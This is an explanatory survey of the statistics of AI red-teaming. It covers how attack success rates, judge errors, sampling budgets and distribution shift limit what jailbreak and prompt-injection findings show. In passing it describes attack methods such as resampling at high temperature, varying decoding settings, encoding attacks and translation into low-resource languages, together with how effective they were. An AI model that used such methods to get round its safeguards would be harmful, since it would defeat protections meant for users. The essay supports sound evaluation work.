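# How far AI security findings generalise across models, settings, datasets and deployments

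## What a security finding is, and what it means for one to generalise

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking an AI system to find behaviour its makers do not want. In the 1960s, the US military used the term for the side that modelled the Soviet Union, and computer security later borrowed it for exercises in which testers play an adversary. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed six publicly documented AI red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers and found no consensus on scope, method or criteria for success. Some red teams consisted of subject experts who worked for months, some of crowdworkers who spent less than an hour per task, and some of other language models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can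 all significantly influence what a red team finds.

Most of the attacks in this field are jailbreaks, prompt injections or data poisoning. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its makers want it to refuse, so the attacker is normally the user. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the user is often the victim. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that this is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. It calls such hidden instructions "indirect" prompt injection, and keeps "direct" for text that a user types to override an application's own instructions. In data poisoning, the attacker plants documents in the training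 data so that the finished model misbehaves, for instance whenever a certain phrase appears.

### Testing a model and testing a system

A model is the trained algorithm alone. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as one or more models combined with data inputs, hardware, software and interfaces. Testers may get access to either, and at different stages. An early snapshot without safeguards shows what the model can do, but it does not have the safety profile of the product that later ships. Only the released product has all its protections, including the detection and enforcement around the model, and by then the public is already using it.

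*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons from more than 80 operations that Microsoft's red team carried out on models and products up to October 2024. Several of the lessons concern how far a finding generalises. Two applications built on the same model may be open to different attacks, so an attack that works on the bare model may fail against the product. A product can also have weaknesses that the model does not. In one video-processing application, the team found that an outdated software component let an attacker reach internal resources, a flaw that prompting the model would not have revealed.

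Whether an attack works also depends on the model's capabilities. A small model may be immune to an encoded instruction because it cannot decode it, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call being "capability constrained", while a larger model can decode the instruction and may follow it. In Microsoft's Phi-3 series, the larger models were generally better at following users' instructions, which the team suspects makes them easier to jailbreak. A vision model that usually refused illegal requests in text often complied when the requests were in an image. The later Phi-3.5 models had safety training only in English, yet their refusals and resistance to jailbreaks held up "surprisingly well" in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. It was still unclear whether this is also true of languages with less training data.

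The remaining lessons are practical. Simple attacks often work as well as mathematically optimised ones. Automation widens coverage but does not replace human judgement, many harms to ordinary users are hard to measure, and securing a system is never finished. Bullwinkel and colleagues also distinguish red teaming from benchmarking, which means running a fixed set of questions on many models. Benchmarks make models easy to compare but measure only harms that somebody has already defined.

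Some writers go further and deny that safety is a property of models at all. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay the Berkman Klein Center (2024) summarises, compare a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment. The reply seems the better guide to interpreting test results. A model's trained refusals carry over into every product built on it, though how much they protect depends on the rest of the product.

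### Four kinds of finding

The most basic finding from red teaming is an existence proof, which shows that a particular failure can happen. One reproduced success is enough. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that much red teaming aims only for this. An existence proof is useful even without measuring how often the attack succeeds, and it stays true of the exact system that failed, whatever later tests show. It is a reason to try the same attack on other systems, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often the attack would work on them.

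A rate is a stronger but more fragile claim. The usual one is the attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals, or of attempts, that a judge (a person, program or model) counts as successes. It estimates a probability that nobody observes directly and that depends on the attack as much as on the model. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model gave a compliant answer to 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% under one attack.

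Some security findings compare systems or attacks. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions and measured the cost of a reliable jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 could each be broken for less than $300, while the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks. Testing under identical conditions removes many sources of error from such a ranking, but the ranking could still differ under other conditions.

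The claim that system A is safer than system B combines a description, an inference and an evaluation. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the three with an analogy from medicine. If 65% of the patients on a new treatment survive three years and 40% of those on the old one do, the difference describes the people in the trial. Expecting the same difference in other patients is an inference, which requires evidence that the trial patients resemble them. Calling the new treatment superior is an evaluation, which also requires that three-year survival be the right thing to measure.

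Rankings can also reverse. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models without a scaffold and inside three kinds of scaffold, the software that breaks a task into steps and passes them to the model. The tests measured properties such as bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), not resistance to attack. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 percentage points worse on sycophancy inside one scaffold than without it, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better on the same items in the same scaffold. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

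A null result is a test in which no attack succeeded. It is the easiest finding to over-read, because "we found nothing" is easily taken to mean "there is nothing". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the absence of identified risks does not imply low risk, particularly when red teams have limited access or resources. Null results can still be informative. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that when a harm is common enough, a few hundred prompts without a failure are stronger evidence about its rate than a single observed failure would be. For rare harms, the single failure is the stronger evidence. A reproduced failure is also strong evidence that a model is capable of a harmful output, while a null result is almost no evidence that it is incapable of one.

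### What every finding depends on

Kaur makes a point about rates that holds for all four kinds of finding: a harm rate is not a property of the model. It belongs to a whole arrangement, and a change in any part can change the number while the model stays the same. The parts are:

- the model, down to the exact version;
- the configuration, meaning the settings under which the model runs, such as its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), sampling temperature, reasoning mode and numerical precision;
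- the attack procedure, with the number of tries, the attacker's knowledge and the budget;
- the inputs, here the set of harmful requests or tasks that the attack tries to get through;
- the judge and its criteria;
- the date, because products, safeguards and attackers' methods all change.

The outcome of one attempt is J(L(x; φ)), where x is an attacked input, L is the model, φ is its configuration and J is the judge. The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An attack success rate counted over attempts is the average of these outcomes, and quoting it alone leaves out the inputs, model, configuration and judge that produced it.

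Suppose that testers apply one known jailbreak method to 100 harmful requests and send each request once to a chat model at its default settings. A judge model marks 30 of the answers as compliance. The 30% figure is an exact record of that test, but only an estimate for other requests of the same sort. If the 100 requests were drawn at random from a larger pool, the rate for the pool could plausibly lie anywhere between about 21% and 40%. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation, from February 2026, makes this distinction for accuracy on a benchmark. It uses "benchmark accuracy" for accuracy on the questions actually asked and "generalized accuracy" for accuracy across the broader universe of similar questions.

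Now ask what the 30% implies about four other targets.

A larger model from the same family has different weights and abilities. Better safety training might lower the attack's success rate, but a better grasp of the attacker's instructions might raise it, as Microsoft's experience with Phi-3 suggests. The attack is worth running on the larger model, because until somebody does, even whether the rate will rise or fall is a guess.

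For a compressed copy, which stores the same weights at lower numerical precision, 30% is a reasonable first guess. But some of the 100 requests were probably close to the boundary between refusal and compliance, and a small disturbance can change the outcome for those in either direction. The number of successful requests might barely change even if different requests succeed, which matters to anyone who has patched against the old list.

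When the chat model is built into an email agent, almost everything except the model differs from the original test. The attacker may be a stranger who sends the user a message, the method is prompt injection rather than a jailbreak, and success might mean a leaked document rather than a harmful answer. The 30% measures something other than the agent's risk, so it isn't even a rough estimate of that risk.

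A product may have changed almost entirely six months after it was tested. Ahmad and colleagues list this among the limits of red teaming, noting that models and systems change often in production and that a risk testers found at one point may be absent from the updated version or may have been under-assessed. Attackers have also had six months to improve their methods. The old figure may therefore be too high or too low, and the original test can't show which.

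### Why a clean test bounds nothing by itself

The inputs may change even if the system stays the same. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it later meets. Let Q be the test distribution, which gives the probability of each possible input appearing in the test, and let P be the equivalent distribution for deployment. Let h(x) be 1 if the system fails on input x and 0 otherwise. The test estimates E_Q[h], the average of h under Q, but the people the system will affect care about E_P[h], the average under P.

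Suppose a system receives only two kinds of input, text that a user types and text inside an attached file. It never fails on typed text and always fails on files. A test that uses only typed text will find no failures, whether it has 1,000 inputs or a million. If nine in ten inputs in deployment are files, the system will fail 90% of the time. Including files in the test helps little if they are very rare. With an average of one file per 100,000 test inputs, a test of 1,000 inputs will still find no failures about 99% of the time.

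Kaur states the general form of the problem, which is that failures can occur in a region of inputs that has almost no probability under the test distribution Q and almost all of the probability under the deployment distribution P. Zero failures in the test therefore place no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment unless some assumption links the two distributions. Likewise, a system that fails constantly in testing may never meet the inputs that cause those failures in deployment.

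One such link is easy to write down. If no kind of input is more than c times as common in deployment as in the test, then the deployment failure rate is at most c times the test failure rate:

P(x) ≤ c · Q(x) for every x implies E_P[h] ≤ c · E_Q[h].

If c = 10, a test that bounds the failure rate at 0.5% bounds it at 5% in deployment. Developers can also link the test to deployment by drawing its inputs from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes de-identified conversations from earlier deployments, has the new model write the next response, and audits those responses.

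Any such link is less reliable in security, because an attacker chooses the inputs. An attacker who discovers that files get through will send only files, and c then has no useful limit. Past traffic is therefore a better guide to accidents than to attacks nobody has thought of yet.

The notation also separates two problems that the word "generalise" covers. New users, languages or documents replace Q with P but leave h unchanged. A larger model, a compressed copy or an updated safeguard replaces h itself, so a test could mislead even if its inputs were perfectly representative. Applying a finding from the old system to the new one requires evidence that the two tend to fail on the same inputs.

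Kaur names three conditions for any inference from a test to deployment. First, the test needs enough data to tell a real signal from sampling noise. Second, its inputs have to represent those of deployment, which is the link between Q and P. Third, robustness has to extend beyond the exact test items, so that a pass reflects something lasting about the system and not a learned refusal of particular phrasings. A larger sample helps only with the first condition, so ten thousand more typed messages would not have exposed the failure on files. Paraphrases, new families of attack and unseen datasets test the third. Kaur judges that existing evaluation programmes, including those of the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluator METR, address the third condition more directly than the other two.

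## What an attack success rate measures

Kaur's conditions concern the step from a test to deployment. Even within the test, it is often unclear what the attack success rate is an estimate of. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the rate has a meaning only relative to a threat model, which is a statement of who attacks, what they want, what they can do and what counts as success. Their version has three parts:

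- s, the success criteria, which assign 1 to a response that is truly a success and 0 to any other;
- D, the goal distribution, which gives the probability of each harmful request an attacker might pursue;
- C, the conditions, meaning the attacker's resources, information and constraints, such as whether the attacker can develop the attack on the target itself.

Together these define the true rate, a, which is the probability that an attack under conditions C, on a request drawn from D, produces a response that meets s. A test can only approximate this rate, because it uses a finite list of requests in place of D and a fallible judge in place of s.

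A precise threat model can still be useless. For example, if an attack counted as successful whenever the response contained the word "hibiscus", testers could measure the success rate perfectly and learn nothing about safety.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing success rates. Conceptual coherence means the true rates behind the two numbers are worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this requirement, however many patients it had. Measurement validity means the measured numbers are accurate estimates of those rates. Neither requirement applies to an existence proof, although someone still has to read the response and confirm that it is a failure.

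Running the same procedure on both systems does not guarantee that either requirement is met. If a benchmark's questions leak into the training data of a system's next version, the old and new scores are no longer comparable, even though the procedure is the same. The procedure also does not always have to be identical. For example, a test for toxic speech in Canada needs one definition of toxicity but different materials in English and French.

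### One try or many

In jailbreak papers, the attack success rate is usually the share of goals achieved rather than the share of attempts that succeed, but papers differ in how many attempts they allow for each goal.

| Quantity | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Single try | Requests that succeed on one attempt |
| Best of K | Requests for which at least one of K attempts succeeds |
| Best single attack | Requests that succeed under whichever one attack does best overall |

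Metric names don't show which measure a paper used, because "Top-1" means best of K in some papers and best single attack in others. Papers also differ on whether they score an attack on the requests used to tune it.

The number of attempts matters because language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so

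P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 0.01, the chance of success is 1% for one attempt, about 39% for 50 and about 98% for 392.

In 2023 Huang and colleagues introduced an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the decoding settings, which control how randomly the model picks each word. They reported a success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat, against 0.31 for an established attack that uses optimisation to search for effective inputs. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two rates measure different things. The new attack drew 8 responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. The older attack drew one response per request. Its search goes through 500 candidate inputs for each request, so a fairer comparison would have tried 392 of them.

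They then reran the experiment with 100 harmful requests, drawing 49 responses to each request at every setting. The single-try rate stayed near 0.2 across most settings and rose only at the highest temperatures (temperature is the main control on randomness), while the best-of-49 rate climbed as temperature rose. Most of the new attack's advantage therefore came from combining random settings with many tries, and little came from settings that made any one try more likely to work. On the smaller 7B model, the single-try rate rose more noticeably with temperature, so the result was less clear.

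The best-of-49 rate can climb while the average stays flat, because it depends on how successes are spread across requests. If a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the single-try and best-of-49 rates are both 0.2. If every request instead succeeds on 20% of tries, the single-try rate is still 0.2, but the best-of-49 rate is above 0.999. Raising the temperature moved Llama 2 from something like the first case towards the second. Many requests became less likely to succeed, but others that had almost never succeeded now did so occasionally.

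Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this observation into a forecast. They assume that the success probabilities of individual requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of tries N, the success rate is then approximately

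1 − c · N^(−α),

where c depends on α and β. A small α means that many requests have probabilities very close to zero, so extra tries help slowly. Using 100 tries per request, the method predicted the rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simple baseline. The fitted values hold only for the particular requests, attack, model and judge.

Because attacks differ in α, their ranking can depend on the budget. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that an attack based on random changes to the text was less successful than a rival with one try but more successful by 15 tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger reversal on the small open model Vicuna-7B. A rephrasing attack allowed up to 25 responses per request succeeded on 64% of requests, while a fictional-scenario attack allowed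 one response succeeded on 32%. When both were allowed up to five, the rephrasing attack fell to 16% and the fictional-scenario attack rose to 66%. The number of responses may not explain the whole reversal, because the change also reduced the number of separate searches the rephrasing attack could run, and nobody repeated the full experiment.

If many tries help every attack, they should also help an attacker who uses no jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this with 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. They sent each request unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, and at least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In the original comparison, the best method scored 88% on the same model, and most scored below 60%. The two studies' judges were not identical, so the five-point gap means little. The original comparison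 used a single response to each unaltered request as its baseline, which made the jailbreaks look far stronger than they would have if the unaltered requests had also been repeated.

A temperature of 2.0 is unusually high. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at 0.8, the default in the popular software Ollama, with 50 plain requests and 100 responses to each. On a single try, Llama 2 7B complied with none of the requests under any of the three judges used. After 100 tries, the success rate was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated the rate at about 42%. Repetition therefore exposes real failures that a single refusal hides, at least in this 2023 model.

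Attacks also have settings, and an attacker who changes them gets another try. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested 36 versions of one encoding attack against Mistral-7B on 100 requests. The best version succeeded on 81% of the requests and the average version on about 16%, but for every request, at least one version succeeded. On the better-defended Llama 3.1 8B, the equivalent figures were 17%, under 3% and 43%. The paper recommends publishing all three figures, because giving only the best version's result overstates how well the attack typically works and understates how many requests a persistent attacker could get through.

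### What counts as success

Judges disagree partly because they apply different definitions of success. The crudest method is keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data, using 50 requests on three models. Keyword matching counted 144 of the 150 cases as successes. A language model judge, which scored each answer on how specific and convincing it was, counted 4. The researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

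One judge may count fewer successes than another on one attack and more on a different attack. In the same study, a trained classifier found no successes for the fictional-scenario attack, while the scoring model found 56 in 150. Without independent labels for each response, readers can't tell which judge is wrong.

The industry consortium MLCommons ran into the same problem when it assembled known attacks for a standard test. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that they could not always reproduce published success rates, partly because papers define success differently. Some count any response that isn't a refusal, others require a real attempt to answer, and others require that the response fulfil the harmful purpose.

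### When the judge is wrong

Even with an agreed definition, a judge makes two kinds of error. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it wrongly marks as successes. If the true single-try success rate is a, real successes contribute TPR × a to the measured rate and false alarms contribute FPR × (1 − a), so

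expected measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how one judge can give different scores to two equally safe systems. The error rates below are one pair that produces their result.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected measured rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

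System B looks 14 points more vulnerable, and reporting the judge's 80% accuracy on both systems would not reveal the problem. Such differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful answer, an error they rarely made with other models. They recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target and each attack.

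If the error rates are known, the formula can be turned round to recover the true rate:

a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with error rates estimated from human-labelled responses. Applied to the table, it gives 0.50 for both systems. But it works only if those error rates also hold for the test responses.

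In the MLCommons benchmark, the judges' error rates cannot have been the same as on the labelled sample. On that sample of 859 responses, the panel of automated judges missed 16.4% of the hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones (TPR 0.836, FPR 0.379). At those rates, eight safe systems would still have an expected measured rate of 37.9%. The benchmark's measured rates were only 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% under attack, so the correction gives a true rate below zero. The judges must have flagged a smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark than in the labelled sample, perhaps because the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. Maple and colleagues say that the absolute rates "should not be treated as precise point estimates". They have more confidence in the relative grades, but warn that judge errors may not cancel out between systems.

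Using the same judge error rates to correct two models' scores can reverse their ranking. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from biology questions rather than security. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with shared error rates widened the deficit to 33 points. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, where its TPR exceeded its FPR by about 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. The correction divides by the gap between TPR and FPR, so it magnifies any mismatch between the shared error rates and a model's own. Fiedler advises measuring the judge on each model and weakening the claim when the gap is small.

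Responses to attacks are harder to judge than ordinary ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, and people agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them. Four other judges did little better than chance on a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses. These results overstate how badly judges do in everyday testing, because the sample left out the plain refusals that judges usually get right. But flagged responses are the ones that an attack success rate counts as successes.

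False alarms also accumulate over repeated tries, just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, a model that never complies will still appear to fail on about 98% of requests after 392 tries at each. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem in an attack that samples up to 10,000 responses per request. In one comparison, the attack had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

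Other judges err in the opposite direction. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found that small judge models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, could agree with a leading model on nearly four fifths of cases but under-report jailbreak success more than twentyfold, because they classified compliant answers as evasive. When most responses in a test are refusals, a judge can make this mistake constantly and still have high overall agreement. Publishing the number of responses in each class exposes the problem without extra work.

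Adding more judges does not reliably help, since they tend to make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. In *Into the Gray Zone* (2026), the judges agreed strongly with one another but overestimated success compared with people's judgments, by 25 percentage points for GPT-5 and 15 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. That test had only 20 responses, so a 25-point gap amounts to five responses.

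A judge's confidence is also a poor indicator of its reliability. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) compared an automated judge with people on 12 models. Agreement fell steeply as a model's attack success rate rose (a correlation of −0.96), while the judge's confidence was only weakly related to agreement. The most vulnerable models were also the smallest and often gave incoherent replies, so vulnerability itself may not be the cause of the lower agreement.

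Human labels are better than an automated judge's, but not perfect. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers relabelled the 84 responses on which the automated judge's label and the first human label differed, without seeing either one. Their labels matched the first human label in 66 cases and the judge's in 18. For *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers independently labelled 1,200 responses as refusals or not. Their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

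### Requests that are not harmful

Even if compliance is judged perfectly, an attack success rate is misleading when the requests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues became suspicious of the 160 requests in the 17-method comparison because models complied with so many of them without any attack. The success rate for these plain requests ranged from 31% to 52% across models and reached 80% to 94% in some categories. Several requests in the adult-content category asked for things like tips on using dating apps, which the providers' policies don't forbid on any reasonable reading.

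They examined the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Complying would clearly break the policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly allowed in two. Many of the requests asked only whether the model could do something forbidden, so a model that answered "yes" would not yet have done it. If a model refused the one clear violation and answered the other nine requests, the attack success rate would be 90%. The original comparison reported a rate above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented it as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban.

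The same weakness affects Chouldechova and colleagues' own resampling result, because the 83% comes from these 160 requests. Some of the answers counted as successes were probably ones that a safe model could give. The weakness affects the comparison with the 17 jailbreak methods less, because those methods were tested on the same requests.

Careful screening can remove harmless requests, but it changes what the rate describes. For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 requests on 12 systems. They kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two systems and ranked them by how many systems had responded safely. Two reviewers then chose 24 of the top 75 requests in each of 11 hazard categories, selecting ones that were clear, harmful and easy to transform into attacks. Human review was important because an automated judge did the first screening, and its false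 alarms could let harmless requests through. The resulting 264 requests were deliberately selected, not randomly sampled from harmful requests, so the 11.08% rate for plain requests is specific to that selection.

Comparisons between categories of harm need particular caution. If a model fails more often on requests about crime than on requests about hate speech, the crime requests in the test may just be easier to get past the model. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate's test in another. The comparison is meaningful if the requests in each category are representative of what people send to a deployed system, because the success rates then measure how often the system fails on each kind of request in real use.

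## From a small test to use at scale

A test usually has hundreds or thousands of requests, while a popular model receives billions. Even if the test requests are representative of what people send to the deployed system, a failure too rare to appear in the test may happen many times a day in use.

### What zero failures rule out

Suppose that testers draw n requests at random from the traffic a system will meet, and that the system fails on each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

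(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 520 requests, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench, the bound is 0.57%, or one request in 174. The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Kaur credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 medical paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand.

A rate of 0.57% would mean about 5,700 failures per million requests. This is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. But a system that fails on 1,000 of every million requests would still pass the 520-request test 59% of the time. To bring the bound down to one failure per million, testers would need about three million requests without a failure. Multiplying a rate by a volume assumes that the average rate stays the same in deployment. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication,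 but only as a first approximation that leaves out adaptive and adversarial behaviour.

The 95% means that a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance if the true rate were above 0.57%. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.57%, because that probability also depends on which rates were plausible before the test.

### How far a clean result shifts the odds

Kaur's approach takes prior beliefs into account by comparing two hypotheses. Under one, the system fails at a higher rate, p_u. Under the other, it fails at a lower rate, p_s, which Kaur usually sets at half of p_u. A clean result on n independent requests multiplies the odds of the higher rate by the likelihood ratio

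[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n.

With 520 requests and rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77. For someone who began at even odds, the clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%. Setting the ratio to a target and solving for n gives the number of clean requests needed. The table also gives the number of requests at which a system with the higher rate has less than a 5% chance of having no failures.

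| What the clean test achieves | p_u = 1 in 100 | p_u = 1 in 1,000 | p_u = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Leaves less than a 5% chance of a false pass | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

How far a clean result must shift the odds depends on the stakes. If a regulator starts at even odds that a system is unsafe and considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the clean result has to cut those odds a hundredfold. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, that takes a modest test of 915 requests. At 1 in 10,000, it takes more than 92,000, while the largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed had 2,100.

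Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a single result can shift the odds under a given testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts, finding no failures cannot halve the odds of a failure rate below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that developers who suspect a harm is that rare should rely on evidence other than benchmarks. A stricter judge that counts borderline answers as failures can sometimes help, because it raises the failure rate and makes it easier to test, but the result then describes borderline answers as well as harmful ones.

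One failure also shifts the odds. If exactly one of n requests fails, the likelihood ratio is

(p_u / p_s) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^(n − 1).

For very rare failures, the second factor is close to 1, so a single failure roughly doubles the odds of the higher rate, while a test with no failures barely changes them. With 520 requests, the two results are equally strong evidence when p_u is about 1.33 in 1,000. Below that rate, a single failure is the stronger evidence, and at 1 in 10,000 it is almost 26 times as strong, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

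When p_u is above 1.33 in 1,000, finding no failures is stronger evidence than finding one. Once p_u exceeds about 2.7 in 1,000, a single failure in 520 requests is also evidence for the lower rate. For example, when p_u is 1 in 100, we would expect about five failures at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower rate, so one failure fits the lower rate better. Kaur's finding that no failures carries 1.4 times the evidence of one failure at this p_u therefore compares two results that both favour safety.

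Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the failure rates are assumptions, since developers of leading models publish few estimates. The factor of two between the hypotheses is also a choice. Testing 1 in 1,000 against 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 2,000 would reduce the 4,602 requests in the table to about 2,560.

Showing that one system is safer than another takes more data than putting an upper limit on one system's failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, testers need about 3,700 prompts for each system. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, they would detect it only 23% of the time.

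### When trials are not independent

The calculations so far count every prompt as a separate trial. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a system that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Ten versions then provide less information than ten unrelated prompts. The usual correction, which comes from Leslie Kish's work on surveys, divides the number of prompts by the design effect:

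1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of prompts in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation within clusters. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines ρ as the share of total variance that comes from differences between clusters. Every prompt counts in full when ρ is 0, while a whole cluster counts as a single prompt when ρ is 1.

Suppose the 520 prompts are ten versions each of 52 templates, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is then 1.9, so the effective sample size is about 274. Using 274 in the zero-failure formula raises the bound from 0.57% to 1.1%. Kaur warns that this substitution is only a rough guide, because the design effect corrects a variance and does not give a count of independent trials. Under a beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own failure probability, the bound is about 0.8%, or 8,000 failures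 per million requests.

Correlations can be much higher than 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. The 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions for each underlying rule, the correlation was about 0.90 and the effective sample size was about 130. Correcting for this widened the margin of error on a model's accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Neither study concerns security, but both have the same structure as a benchmark built from templates.

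Sampling several responses to each prompt causes a similar problem. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which found harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the report did not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the most relevant to users because they receive individual responses.

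Developers' reports of zero successes also differ in what they count. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google's counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these numbers can simply replace n in the zero-failure formula. A "0%" reported without a total or a rounding rule is even less informative, because it may not mean zero successes, as four successes in 1,000 attempts also round to 0%.

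Adaptive red teaming is an extreme case of dependence between prompts. If an expert sends 100 prompts and chooses each one based on the last answer, they have run one trial, because all the prompts are part of one search. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Counting each prompt as a trial would make the sample behind a null result look up to 100 times as large as it is. Kaur's reporting template includes the unit of analysis for this reason.

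One trial can still be strong evidence. Suppose a campaign breaks 90% of systems with a certain flaw and 10% of systems without it. A failed campaign then multiplies the odds of the flaw by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. If systems with the flaw fail on 1 in 1,000 prompts in a fixed benchmark and those without it fail on 1 in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence. If the campaign instead breaks 85% of systems without the flaw, each failed campaign multiplies the odds by only two thirds, and five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one in the first case.

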